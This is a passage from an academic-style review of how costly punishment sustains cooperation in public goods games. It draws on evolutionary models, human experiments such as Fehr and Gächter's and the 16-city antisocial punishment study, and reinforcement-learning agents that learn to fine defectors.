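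Competition between groups can have the same effect without a fund. *The evolution of altruistic punishment* (Boyd, Gintis, Bowles and Richerson, 2003) starts from the fact that the cost of punishing depends on how many defectors there are, while the cost of contributing does not. In the four-player game, contributing instead of defecting always costs an agent 12 tokens, but if 1% of agents defect, a punisher spends only 0.15 of a token per round on average. Groups with many punishers lose less to defection and so win more conflicts with other groups. This advantage can outweigh the small cost of punishing, but it could rarely outweigh the 12-token cost of contributing.

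The argument requires that groups stay different from one another, so it weakens when agents move between them often. It also requires that punishers lose less payoff as defection becomes rare, which would not hold for an agent that has to spend resources on monitoring in every round.

Panchanathan and Boyd (2004), in *Indirect reciprocity can stabilize cooperation without the second-order free rider problem*, remove the cost of punishing. Their agents play a public goods game and then meet in pairs, in which one can help the other at a cost. Agents who contributed refuse to help those who did not. Suppose that helping costs 2 tokens and is worth 6 to the recipient. Each agent that refuses to help a defector saves 2 tokens, and three refusals cost the defector 18, more than the 12 it gained by defecting. A second-order free rider, which helps the defector anyway, ends up 2 tokens worse off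 than the agents that refuse.

Withholding help from defectors works only if the help a defector loses is worth more than the contribution it saved. Agents must also know who defected, and their reputation rules must distinguish a justified refusal from meanness. The model assumes a population whose members already help each other. As Hauert and colleagues point out, this model and those based on group selection explain how punishment can last but not how it starts.

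### Getting started when punishers are rare

Hauert and colleagues address that question by letting agents stay out of the game. In their model, random samples of five agents from a population of 100 can play a public goods game. Contributing costs 1 and the pool triples, so each player earns 2 if all contribute and nothing if all defect. An agent that stays out always earns 1.

When most agents defect, staying out earns more, so nonparticipants spread. The few agents that still join then play in small groups. In a group of two, each unit contributed returns 1.5 to its contributor, so even a selfish agent gains by contributing, and a punisher has at most one defector to fine. Plain contributors or punishers can now take over. Defectors soon replace plain contributors, and the cycle starts again, but punishers stay until drift reduces their numbers.

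When mutations were rare and participation was voluntary, the population consisted entirely of punishers 72% of the time, contributors who did not punish 14%, nonparticipants 9% and defectors 5%. When participation was compulsory, it consisted entirely of defectors almost all the time. Punishing nonparticipants as heavily as defectors reduced the punishers' share of the time to 40%, because punishment then had more trouble getting established.

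Letting players opt out does not combine well with every other remedy. When *Joint effects of voluntary participation and group selection* added this option to competition between groups, cooperation fell in small groups and rose in large ones only under a limited range of conditions. Players also cannot opt out of some public goods. Hauert and colleagues give the climate as an example.

Boyd, Gintis and Bowles (2010), in *Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare*, keep participation compulsory and instead let punishers hold back until they have company. The agents meet in groups of 18, and play goes as follows:

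1. Each agent that is willing to punish pays for a signal that tells the others so.
2. If enough others have signaled, the punishers contribute, and afterwards they fine anyone who did not.
3. If too few have signaled, they defect like everyone else and lose only the price of the signal.

Punishers also lose less payoff when there are more of them. With n punishers, each gives up k/n² to fine one defector, for a total of k/n. So four punishers together give up a quarter of what one would alone.

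Second-order free riders, who cooperate but don't punish, don't displace these punishers because some groups contain exactly the minimum number of punishers needed for enforcement. If a punisher in such a group stopped punishing, enforcement would end and that punisher would lose the benefits of cooperation. In groups with more punishers than the minimum, free riding is still advantageous. The population settles at a mix of punishers and non-punishers where these two effects balance.

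Signaling has to lower an agent's payoff enough that it can't gain by signaling and then failing to punish. Even so, punishers can't spread when rare if groups form at random, because each is usually the only one in its group and loses by sending a signal that nobody answers. Boyd, Gintis and Bowles let agents meet their own type slightly more often than chance, at a relatedness of 0.07, their rough estimate for human foraging groups. Punishers that needed one to three others before punishing could then spread when rare if the group gained four times what a contributor gave up, but not if it gained only twice as much. Four punishers in a group of 18 were enough to secure about two thirds of the gains available with higher thresholds.

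Hetzer and Sornette (2009), in *Other-regarding preferences and altruistic punishment*, ran a simulation with the same setup as the example here: four players, 20 tokens each, and fines that take 3 tokens for every token the punisher spends. The agents began without contributing or punishing, and each randomly changed its willingness to punish whenever it was dissatisfied. In one version, agents were dissatisfied if they had contributed at least as much as the others and earned no more. Their punishment then settled near the level in Fehr and Gächter's experiments. A full contributor spent about 4 tokens to fine a complete defector about 12, the amount the defector had gained by not contributing. The simulation assumes this dislike of being exploited and does not explain how it arose. It also leaves out fines on agents that contributed more than the punisher.

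### When defectors can punish too

Most of the models so far let only contributors punish, and let them punish only agents that broke a rule. Some people also punish cooperators, so modelers have tested what happens without these restrictions. *The evolution of antisocial punishment in optional public goods games* (Rand and Nowak, 2011) removed them from the game with optional participation. An agent could contribute, defect or stay out, and could separately punish or spare each of the three groups, which gives 3 × 2³ = 24 strategies. Selection no longer favored cooperation, and a good deal of antisocial punishment evolved.

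García and Traulsen traced this collapse to the assumption that nonparticipants can punish and be fined. They compared the original four strategies, the full 24, and an intermediate set of nine in which participants could punish each other in any way but nonparticipants could neither punish nor be fined. With strong selection, the nine strategies produced as much cooperation as the original four, and cooperation collapsed only with all 24. A population escapes general defection when individuals stay out, and participants who can fine those individuals can remove the advantage of staying out.

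The right set depends on the situation. García and Traulsen argue that agents that took no part in a group hunt, and could not see who did what, could hardly punish the hunters. They add that whether the hunters could punish those agents would vary from case to case. The designer of a platform for AI agents can settle this by allowing sanctions only among agents that took part in the same task.

Defectors can abuse funds too, by setting one up to fine contributors. In García and Traulsen (2019), *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space*, such funds lowered cooperation by about 6 percentage points when agents could not see which funds existed before deciding whether to contribute. Few agents supported these hostile funds at any one time, but their presence changed which strategies replaced which others.

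When agents could see the funds before deciding whether to contribute, the threat disappeared. The population settled into a mixture of supporters, who paid for a fund against defectors, and opportunists, who paid nothing for the fund but contributed whenever one existed. In groups of five, contributing cost 1 and supporting the fund cost 0.7. A supporter always earned 1.3. An opportunist earned 2 if at least one of the other four members was a supporter and 0 otherwise. If x is the share of opportunists, an opportunist therefore earned 2(1 − x⁴) on average. The two types earn the same when x is about 0.77. Supporters then make up 23% of the population, yet about 73% of groups have a fund and cooperate.

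The opportunists are second-order free riders, but they do less harm than plain contributors. They stop contributing where nobody pays for enforcement, so defectors have nothing to exploit there. When an agent starts a fund, they immediately contribute again. An agent that backs a hostile fund alone loses more in fines than it saves by defecting. This solution requires agents to see the fund before they act and to believe that it will pay out.

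Another reply comes from models in which agents interact only with their neighbors, so contributors can cluster and benefit mainly each other. In *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment* (2017), Szolnoki and Perc placed contributors, defectors, punishers of defectors and punishers of contributors (antisocial punishers) on a grid. Antisocial punishment did not harm cooperation where clustering alone could sustain it. Where cooperation needed punishment, antisocial punishers survived only if punishing lowered their own payoff by little relative to the loss it imposed. Otherwise ordinary defectors, who kept more of their payoff by leaving the punishment of contributors to others, outcompeted them. These free riders then formed a layer that shielded the cooperating punishers.

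### Punishing where it works, and copying one's own kind

Researchers have recently tried to make punishment more effective in spatial models by varying it from place to place. In Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki (2025), *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games*, each agent on a grid belongs to five overlapping groups of five. Ordinary punishers always impose the same fine. A second type of punisher doubles both the fine and its own spending on punishment in groups where at least half the members contribute. In a reversed version of the model, it doubles them where fewer than half do.

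Doubling fines in cooperative groups worked better than the reverse. With the pool multiplied by 2.5 and each fine costing the punisher 0.4 of a contribution, defectors no longer dominated once the basic fine reached about 0.46 of a contribution, compared with about 0.54 in the reversed version. When fines doubled in cooperative groups, punishers spent little deep inside areas full of defectors, where one more fine rarely changed anything, and concentrated on the borders of cooperative areas. Each defector that switched there strengthened the cooperative majority in neighboring groups, which triggered double fines further along the border.

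Lee and colleagues present the roughly 15% difference as a saving over uniform punishment, but both thresholds come from context-dependent rules. The thresholds also measure how large the fine must be, not how much punishers spend in total. The advantage nearly disappeared in the simulations with a pool multiplier of 4 and punishment costing 0.9 per fine, where defectors ended with 45% to 49% of the grid under either rule.

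A different remedy works on whom agents resemble. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, study ten agents that can contribute, defect, stay out, or contribute and punish, and that adjust the probability of each action in the direction that raises their own payoff. They show that an agent's incentive to punish rather than merely contribute equals

−k × (expected number of defectors among the others),

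where k is the cost of a fine. The incentive is negative whenever anyone might defect, so agents learn to leave punishment to others. With fines on defectors alone, no starting point led to lasting cooperation. When punishers also fined plain contributors, as under Axelrod's metanorm, some starting points did, and one of three simulated runs found its way there.

Dong and colleagues then dropped the metanorm and added homophily, the tendency of similar agents to behave alike. Punishers and plain contributors counted as similar because both contribute, so whichever type was in the minority switched to the majority type with a probability of 0.2. Stable cooperation became possible again, from a wider range of starting points than under the metanorm.

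Homophily succeeds because it penalizes being different without lowering the punishers' payoffs or creating a further duty that agents could shirk. But if plain contributors outnumber punishers, the same rule turns the punishers into plain contributors. A designer who builds homophily into agents must therefore also make sure that most contributors punish at the start.

### Agents that are copied or selected

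The models apply most directly to AI agents whose operators copy the most successful ones. An operator that retires its lowest-earning agents and duplicates the instructions of its highest-earning ones is running an imitation process, however sophisticated the agents are. Punishment can then disappear through drift. If no agent has defected for months, operators lose nothing by deleting the punishment routine, and one after another may do so until too few punishers remain to deter a defector.

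The rarity of cooperating punishers is a smaller problem for designers than for biologists, because one developer could make more than 45% of the agents in the four-player game cooperating punishers from the start, without waiting for mutations. But this ability undermines a common assumption of the models, that new strategies appear in one agent at a time and either spread or vanish before the next arrives. An update to a widely used model could remove the willingness to punish from most of a population overnight as easily as add it.

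Designers can also pay for enforcement directly. Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Emergence of Punishment in Social Dilemma with Environmental Feedback*, apply the replicator equation to two populations, one that plays a public goods game and one of third parties that watch the players and may fine defectors. Any starting mixture of strategies ends in full cooperation and full punishment if two conditions hold. First, third parties that are ready to punish must earn more than those that are not, even when the player they watch cooperates. Second, when the player defects, the extra earnings must exceed the cost of the fine. If only one condition holds, the outcome can depend on the starting mixture, or the strategies can cycle indefinitely. A platform that paid its policing agents only per fine would violate the first condition, since those agents would earn nothing extra when players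 cooperate.

Such models cannot guarantee that a particular group of AI agents is safe from defectors. García and Traulsen expect mechanisms that align individual and group payoffs to work however agents learn, which is a reason to take the broad findings seriously. But they warn that stability is easy to establish only against a known list of strategies, and they doubt that commercial agents will ever be fully open to inspection. Adding seemingly irrelevant strategies overturned the results for optional participation. Agents built by competing developers could deviate in many more than 24 ways, and agents that learn from their own rewards can also change strategy mid-game without copying anyone.

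## What the option to punish does in experiments with people

Evolutionary models start with some agents that are willing to punish and show whether those agents would last. To test whether people are willing to punish, economists have paid them to play the public goods game with and without a second stage in which they can fine one another. Researchers who study AI agents have copied several of these designs.

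### Contributions with and without fines

Fehr and Gächter ran their experiments with 112 students in 1996. Groups of four played ten rounds with fines and ten without, with the stakes from the earlier examples (20 tokens each and a return of 0.4). In some sessions, the same four people stayed together. In others, the computer reshuffled 24 people into new groups every round, so a punisher had almost no chance of benefiting if the target reformed.

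| Average contribution, out of 20 | All rounds, no fines | All rounds, fines | Last round, no fines | Last round, fines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the tenth and last round, 82.5% of the people in fixed groups contributed all their tokens when fines were allowed, and 53% of the same people contributed nothing when fines were not allowed. Everyone knew in advance which round was the last. If all the players had been selfish and had known that about each other, they would have reasoned backward from that round and neither fined anyone nor contributed in any round.

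Each punishment point took 10% of the target's earnings for the round, and the cost per point rose as a punisher assigned more points. One point cost 1 token, three cost 4 and ten cost 30. A single punisher would therefore have to spend 30 tokens to wipe out a defector's earnings, while three who split the ten points would spend only 14 in total.

Players mostly fined those who contributed less than the others, and fined them more the further they fell short. In fixed groups, a member who gave at least 14 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to take about two thirds of their earnings. Members who were fined after holding something back raised their contribution in the next round in 89% of cases. The threat of fines also raised contributions, which jumped in the first round after the experimenters introduced fines, before anyone had been fined.

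Fehr and Gächter think anger drives the punishment. They asked 33 other people to imagine meeting a group member who had contributed 2 when the rest gave between 14 and 18, and their median anger rating was 6 out of 7. This resembles the "little morality" of the ostracism model. In additional sessions where nobody met the same person twice, people still punished, including in the last round. A follow-up, *Altruistic Punishment in Humans* (Fehr and Gächter, 2002), uses the term "altruistic punishment" for fines that lower the punisher's payoff and bring the punisher no material gain. Cooperation flourished when people could punish this way and broke down otherwise.

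### Choosing a group that punishes

People might contribute more under the threat of fines but still prefer a group without fines. Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach tested this in 2006 by letting people choose between the two. Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues describe the original experiment and repeat it on a larger scale in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (2023).

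The 84 original participants played in sets of 12 for 30 rounds. At the start of each round, each person joined either a group with sanctions or a group without them. Everyone then received 20 tokens to contribute or keep, and each group's pool grew by a factor of 1.6. Everyone then received another 20 tokens, which members of the sanctioning group could spend to punish or reward one another. Spending one token either took 3 tokens from another member or gave that member 1.

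In the first round, only 37% of participants chose the group with sanctions. On average, they contributed more than those in the other group (13.0 tokens against 7.2) but earned less (39.2 against 44.3). By the last round, 93% were in the sanctioning group. Its members now contributed 19.3 tokens and earned 51.4, close to the 52 each would earn if everyone contributed fully and nobody spent anything on sanctions. The few people in the other group contributed 3.2 and earned 41.9. Most members of the sanctioning group left the punishing to others, since only about 22% of its high contributors punished.

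Lo Iacono and colleagues repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European laboratories. Five laboratories met all the criteria for success that the researchers had set in advance. In Oxford, only 64% of participants ended up in the group with sanctions, and they earned 42.6 tokens compared with 41.3 in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. Warsaw also fell short because the difference in earnings there was not statistically significant.

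These results show that a group with sanctions can attract members away from one without them. They are weaker evidence of how sanctions change the behavior of a given set of people, because participants chose their own group. Those who stayed in the sanction-free group to the end may have been those who most wanted to free ride. Members of the sanctioning group could also give rewards, so fines may not explain the whole effect.

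### What the fines destroy

Higher contributions do not guarantee higher earnings. At the usual rate, a punisher spends 1 token to fine another player 3, so the group loses 4. Each token contributed to the four-player pool adds only 0.6 to the group's wealth, so contributions must rise by almost 7 tokens for each token spent on fines before the group is better off.

Groups usually bear most of the cost of punishment early and gain from it later. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, the option to punish lowered earnings by about 40% in the first round. Groups with fixed membership were earning more with the option than without it by the fourth round, and about 20% more in the last. Groups whose members changed every round needed nine rounds to get ahead.

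Gächter, Renner and Sefton (2008) tested whether the effect of punishment depends on how long a group plays together. *Why punishment is worth it in the end* (Yong, 2008) reports that 207 people played in fixed groups of three for either 10 or 50 rounds, and knew how many rounds they would play. Each token contributed returned 0.5 tokens to every member, and each token spent on a fine took three from the person fined. In the 10-round games, the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens per round but lowered earnings by 4.7. In the 50-round games, it raised contributions by 9.6 and earnings by about 3.

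These figures also allow a rough estimate of how much people punished. In a group of three, each extra token contributed adds 0.5 tokens to the group's wealth, so the extra contributions added 1.8 tokens per player per round in the short games and 4.8 in the long ones. Fines must therefore have destroyed about 6.5 tokens per player per round in the short games and 1.8 in the long ones.

The longer game gave people time to recover their losses, and players who knew they had 50 rounds ahead also contributed more and fined less in the first ten rounds than players who had only ten. The benefit disappeared in the fiftieth round, when people could free ride or punish without consequences and earnings fell sharply.

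The long-run gain also depends on players fining the right people. When Ambrus and Greiner (2011) gave players imperfect information about contributions, the usual kind of fine lowered earnings even in long games.

### When the target can hit back

In most of these experiments, players could not find out who had fined them. Nikiforakis (2008), in *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games*, let players punish those who had fined them. Cooperators became less willing to fine free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than they did without fines. Nikiforakis's 2004 working paper on the same experiment reports that cooperation declined both in fixed groups and in groups that changed every round.

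Engelmann and Nikiforakis (2012), in *In the long-run we are all dead*, asked whether a long game is still beneficial when players can take revenge. They had 30 groups of four students play for 30 rounds, with ten groups under each of three sets of rules. The first set allowed no fines. The second allowed one chance to fine per round and gave players new identification numbers each round, so nobody could take revenge in a later round. Under the third, players kept their numbers, saw who had fined whom, and could keep fining within a round until everyone stopped or too few had earnings left.

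| Average per player per round | No fines | Fines without revenge | Fines with revenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, rounds 1–15 | 5.9 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Contribution, rounds 16–30 | 4.5 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| Tokens spent on fines, rounds 1–15 | – | 0.96 | 1.05 |
| Tokens spent on fines, rounds 16–30 | – | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Earnings, rounds 1–15 | 23.5 | 23.6 | 23.5 |
| Earnings, rounds 16–30 | 22.7 | 27.7 | 24.3 |

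For the first 15 rounds, the losses from fines almost exactly cancelled the gains from cooperation, whether or not players could take revenge. After that, players who could not take revenge fined each other much less, and they earned 5 tokens a round more than players in games without fines. Where players could take revenge, contributions and spending on fines both stayed fairly high, and the earnings advantage was too small to be statistically significant.

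Two of the ten groups were caught up in long feuds and did most of the late punishing. With so few groups, the difference in earnings between fines with and without revenge was not significant either, so the experiment does not establish that revenge always cancels the benefit of punishment. It shows that a long game does not guarantee a benefit, and that an average can hide a few groups in which punishment gets out of hand.

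Contributions held up here, unlike in Nikiforakis's earlier experiment, possibly because other members could punish someone who took revenge. Engelmann and Nikiforakis suggest that the danger of feuds may be why real groups often leave punishment to a few people, such as the police or the head of a department.

### Fines on people who contributed

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran one game with 1,120 undergraduates in 16 cities. They adapted the design of *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*. Fixed groups of four played ten rounds with fines and ten without, again with 20 tokens, a return of 0.4 and fines at 1 to 3. These are some of the average contributions:

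| City | Without fines | With fines |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 9.3 | 18.0 |
| Copenhagen | 11.5 | 17.7 |
| Melbourne | 4.9 | 14.1 |
| Minsk | 10.5 | 12.9 |
| Muscat | 10.0 | 9.9 |
| Riyadh | 7.6 | 6.9 |
| Athens | 6.4 | 5.7 |

The option to punish raised contributions in 11 of the cities, though the evidence was weak in some of them, and made no significant difference in the other five. Earlier experiments of this kind in the United States and Western Europe had always found an increase, so researchers who had worked only there could easily have assumed the effect was universal.

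People in all 16 cities fined free riders, and the cities differed only a little in how harshly they did so. They differed far more in antisocial punishment, which Herrmann and colleagues define as fining someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher. In some cities, people fined these contributors as heavily as they fined free riders. Cities with more antisocial punishment had lower contributions, with a rank correlation of −0.90. The same pattern held among groups within a city, where contributions were about 1.3 tokens lower for each additional point of average antisocial punishment, but only 0.5 tokens higher for each additional point of average punishment for free riding.

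This definition is broad enough to include someone who gave 3 tokens and fined a member who gave 4, even though the target also gave little. Some of these punishers may have wanted everyone to give more. Revenge is another likely motive. Players did not know who had fined them, but those who received more fines in one round did more antisocial punishing in the next, perhaps because they guessed that high contributors had fined them.

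Antisocial punishment was harsher in countries with a weaker rule of law, and in those where people were more willing to excuse tax evasion and fare dodging. These are correlations among groups of students, so they can't show what caused the difference. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works best alongside trusted legal institutions and is a poor replacement for them.

In later experiments by Fehr and colleagues, antisocial punishment almost disappeared when judges, rather than ordinary members, decided on the sanctions. But paying the punisher can reduce cooperation. In the four experiments combined in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (2025), 3,099 people decided whether to split $20 evenly. They were less likely to do so when a third party could profit from punishing them than when it could punish them without pay. People may have doubted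 that a paid punisher was responding to what they had done.

### When punishing replaces cooperating

*Winners don't punish* (2008) reports one of the best-known results against punishment, from a game with a different structure. Dreber and colleagues had 104 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in anonymous pairs, choosing each round to cooperate, defect or punish. After each round there was a 75% chance of another, so a game lasted four rounds on average. The option to punish increased cooperation but not average earnings, and the highest earners punished least.

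A player who punished in this game did not cooperate in that round. Players therefore chose between withdrawing cooperation for free and also paying to hurt the partner. In a pair, withdrawing cooperation already harms the defector and no one else, so paying to punish added little.

Under these rules, players could not punish while continuing to cooperate, as they can in the public goods game. *Winners don't punish* is good evidence that paying to escalate a dispute between two people is unwise, but it does not test punishment by people who keep cooperating.

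### One game in 180 versions

The experiments differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why their results disagree. Meta-analyses, which pool published results, have the same problem and can also miss unpublished experiments. Alsobay, Rand and colleagues (2025) therefore varied the game systematically in *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games*. They ran 180 versions of it online, each with and without fines, with 7,100 people. Groups had 2 to 20 members and played for 1 to 30 rounds. The versions also differed in the return on contributions, the price of fines and whether players could chat, among other things.

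In the first 160 versions, fines raised average contributions from 73% to 80% of what players had but lowered earnings from 0.71 to 0.63, on a scale where 0 means nobody contributes and 1 means everyone contributes everything. In the other 20 versions, which the researchers ran several times each to check their findings, earnings dropped from 0.72 to 0.68, just short of statistical significance. The effect on earnings varied widely between versions. In one of the 20, fines cut earnings from 0.72 to 0.40, and in another they raised them from 0.63 to 0.81.

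Whether players could chat was by far the best predictor of whether fines would help. Longer games made fines more beneficial only when players could chat. Chatting may let people agree on what counts as free riding and who will punish it, and so avoid revenge and excessive fines.

That last result is hard to reconcile with Engelmann and Nikiforakis's experiment, where fines without revenge raised earnings over 30 rounds even though players could not talk. One reason may be that Alsobay and colleagues' players contributed 73% even without fines, about twice as much as Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups. Fines cannot raise contributions much when most people already cooperate, but they still destroy tokens.

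The price and strength of fines hardly helped to predict the outcome, which is surprising because so much depended on the rate in the four-player example. Alsobay and colleagues suggest that the setting may matter more than the fine, but they warn that their statistical model may have missed the effect. They also asked 53 academics and 500 other people to forecast the results of the 20 test versions, and none did better than the model.

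Rewards are an alternative to fines that need not destroy wealth. In 2009, Rand and colleagues reported that rewards kept contributions at least as high as fines did and left players with higher earnings. Each reward was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver, so it added to the group's wealth. A reward that only moves a token from one player to another, as in the experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, adds nothing. Rewards also have to continue for as long as people cooperate, while a credible threat of fines costs little once everyone cooperates. Alsobay and colleagues found that fines did less harm, or more good, when players could also reward one another.

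### Punishment outside the laboratory

The philosopher Francesco Guala objected in 2012 that these experiments show what people do when a researcher gives them a way to punish, which may not be how communities sustain cooperation. In Guala's reading of the field evidence, people in small societies seldom sacrifice much to punish a free rider. They rely more on gossip, ridicule and shunning, or they act together so that no one person has to sacrifice much.

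Fehr and Gächter give the example of the British miners' strike of 1984, when mining communities boycotted shops and cinemas to isolate people who supported the strike-breaking union, and expelled them from football teams, bands and choirs. These punishments were severe for the targets, but each neighbor who took part gave up little.

Experiments outside universities only partly answer Guala. In *Costly Punishment Across Human Societies*, Henrich and colleagues (2006) had 1,762 adults from 15 populations on five continents play games in which they could give up money to punish others. Some people in every population did so, but the proportion varied widely. Students are therefore not the only people willing to punish, but these participants were also using an option that researchers had given them.

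Observing people in public places comes closer to testing Guala's view that costly punishment is uncommon. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite a 2012 field experiment by Balafoutas and Nikiforakis, which found that fear of retaliation is an important reason people don't punish strangers who break a norm. This supports Guala's view, but it also suggests that some people would punish if it were safer.

Punishment can matter even when it is rare, because a threat that works seldom has to be carried out. In Engelmann and Nikiforakis's groups without revenge, spending on fines fell by 70% between the first and second halves of the game while contributions rose. But anyone who applies this argument to a real community has to show that its members believe in the threat.

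Public disapproval does not always fully replace fines. In the 40-round experiment reported in *Expressed disapproval does not sustain long-term cooperation as effectively as costly punishment* (2024), contributions rose throughout when players could fine one another, but rose and then declined when they could only express disapproval publicly. Disapproval may be more powerful in a village, where someone with a bad reputation can lose friends, trade and help, than in a laboratory, where it has no further consequences for the target.

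## Reinforcement-learning agents that must learn to cooperate and to punish

A reinforcement-learning agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and comes to favor the actions that brought more reward. It starts without the knowledge of free riding that people bring to a public goods experiment, and without the resentment that many of them feel toward it. Researchers have used such agents to test whether cooperation and punishment can both arise from trial and error.

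### Why a learner stops punishing

In independent reinforcement learning, each agent learns only from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its surroundings. A common method is Q-learning. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward it will collect from now on if it takes action a in situation s. After each action, it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)].

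Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it faces next, and the maximum is taken over the actions a′ it could take there. The learning rate α sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and γ is the discount factor, written δ in the repeated games above. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but it sometimes picks one at random to keep exploring. In a deep Q-network (DQN), a neural network computes the estimates.

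In the earlier four-player game, there is one defector and three contributors, and fines take 15 tokens for every 5 spent. The defector has learned that defecting brings 44 tokens and contributing brings 32. Its estimates ignore later rounds, and α is 0.1. When one contributor fines it, it receives 29 tokens, and its estimate for defecting falls by a tenth of the difference, from 44 to 42.5. That estimate falls below 32 only after 16 fines in a row. By contrast, people in Fehr and Gächter's fixed groups usually responded to a single round of fines.

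Those 16 fines would have cost the punisher 80 tokens. A reformed defector is worth 8 tokens a round to the punisher, so it could earn them back in ten rounds, but a Q-learner is unlikely to keep fining long enough to reform the defector. It earns 19 tokens when it fines and 24 when it doesn't, so it soon learns not to fine. After that it fines only when it explores, and the defector's estimate recovers between fines.

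*Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems* (Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi, 2019) describes this as a problem of credit assignment, or working out which action caused which reward. The return on an action depends partly on what the other agents learn from it, which the reward for that round leaves out. The other agents also keep changing as they learn, so an estimate of that return that was once accurate can become wrong.

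Agents also have to learn to punish selectively before they can learn to cooperate. Untrained agents act at random, so they fine contributors as often as defectors, and contributing doesn't protect an agent from fines. In the four-player game, contributing pays only if each of the other three is at least 27 percentage points more likely to fine a defector than a contributor. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020) makes the same point about social rules in general, which agents learn to follow only if the group has learned to punish reliably. But agents won't learn to punish defectors unless doing so brings them more reward than leaving defectors alone.

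### Early experiments in grid worlds

Much of this research uses grid worlds, two-dimensional boards on which agents move and collect items. Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien (2021) summarize the early work in *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents*. In 2017, Leibo and colleagues extended social dilemmas to grid worlds and found that cooperation depended on conditions such as how plentiful the shared resource was. The same year, Perolat and colleagues let agents gather apples from a common stock and fire a beam that removed any agent it hit from the game for 25 steps. Firing took time that the agent could have spent gathering, but a hit left more apples for the remaining agents, including the one that fired. An agent might therefore fire to get more apples for itself or to protect the stock.

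In 2018, Hughes and colleagues gave agents a dislike of unequal outcomes, which led the agents to cooperate more. The researchers built in this preference rather than having the agents learn it, as Hetzer and Sornette did with the dislike of exploitation in their simulation.

Anastassacos and colleagues changed who played with whom rather than the rewards. Their agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs, and each could see only the others' last moves. Agents paired at random learned to defect every time. Agents that could choose their partners first learned to pick cooperators and exploit them, but after about 15,000 episodes most had settled on something close to tit-for-tat. Selfish learners can therefore discover for themselves how to withdraw cooperation from defectors, at least in pairs, where doing so harms only the defector.

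### Paying agents to punish

In *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025) tested how much a punisher's reward matters. Populations of five DQN agents played a prisoner's dilemma in pairs and could then fine one another. Each agent had separate networks for playing, for punishing and, in some versions, for choosing a partner. Dasgupta and Musolesi ran 20 simulations of each version, each lasting 2,000 episodes of ten rounds.

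With direct punishment, each player decided whether to fine its own partner. With third-party punishment, two agents from outside the pair each decided whether to fine one of the players. A third version allowed both. Each version ran with and without partner choice, giving six kinds of population. Agents that chose partners saw everyone's reputation score. The score rose by 1 for cooperating and by 2 for fining a defector, and fell by 1 for defecting and by 3 for fining a cooperator.

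Each fine took 3 units of reward from its target and 10 from the agent that imposed it. If the target had defected, the punisher received a bonus. In one scheme the bonus was 7, so a punisher lost 3 overall by fining a defector. In the other it was 12, so the punisher gained 2.

All six populations learned to cooperate with the larger bonus, but with the smaller one, none learned to punish and all ended in defection. The target lost the same amount in both schemes, so the fine was large enough to deter defection, but the populations that failed had no agents willing to impose it. Those agents learned by trial and error what evolutionary models predict for second-order free riders.

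A good reputation did not make up for the loss, although it could bring a punisher more games with more partners. This part of the result is less certain because the simulation may have been too short. In the experiment by Anastassacos and colleagues, partner choice produced cooperation without fines, but only after about 2,500 episodes of general defection, which is longer than Dasgupta and Musolesi's entire simulation. Dasgupta and Musolesi report that 2,000 episodes were enough for behavior to settle, and the two designs differ in other ways, so it is hard to say whether a longer run would have ended differently.

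With the larger bonus, the kinds of punishment compared as follows by the end of training:

| Who could punish | Cooperation | Total reward | Fines on cooperators |
|---|---|---|---|
| The partner | Lowest | High; highest with partner choice | Almost none |
| Third parties | Higher | Lower | Some continued |
| Both | Highest, and reached soonest | Lowest | Some continued |

Third-party punishment thus produced more cooperation but less reward, because of what the agents had a chance to learn. Under direct punishment, they first fined both cooperators and defectors, and most defected. After about episode 140, they discovered that fining defectors was profitable. They had plenty of defectors to practice on, so they learned to fine only defectors. Cooperation rose quickly from about episode 350.

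As defectors became rare, agents had fewer chances to profit from fining them, and by episode 475 these populations punished less than any others. The remaining defectors faced little risk of punishment, and about 10% of agents still defected at the end in populations where agents could choose partners. Wang and colleagues' evolutionary model suggested the same weakness in rewarding punishers only for each fine.

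Under third-party punishment, agents fined mostly defectors from early on, so cooperation rose sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that it rose too fast for all the agents to learn whom to punish, because they met too few defectors. The agents went on fining some cooperators. A fine on a defector reduces the group's total reward by 1, since the punisher gains 2 and the target loses 3. A fine on a cooperator reduces it by 13, because the punisher gets no bonus. A few misdirected fines can therefore reduce total reward more than many justified ones. Populations with both kinds of punishment had twice as many opportunities to fine cooperators by mistake.

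The comparison has two weaknesses. Dasgupta and Musolesi gave each arrangement the information that suited it best, so agents could see reputations when deciding whether to cooperate under third-party punishment but not under direct punishment. This may explain some of the difference in cooperation. The totals also include the bonus as income without deducting it from anyone. The target's 3 units could not cover a bonus of 12, so on a real platform somebody else would have to pay it. If the group paid, a justified fine would destroy 13 units, the same as an unjustified one. Direct punishment would probably still do better, since those agents ended up fining least, but the losses early in training would look much larger.

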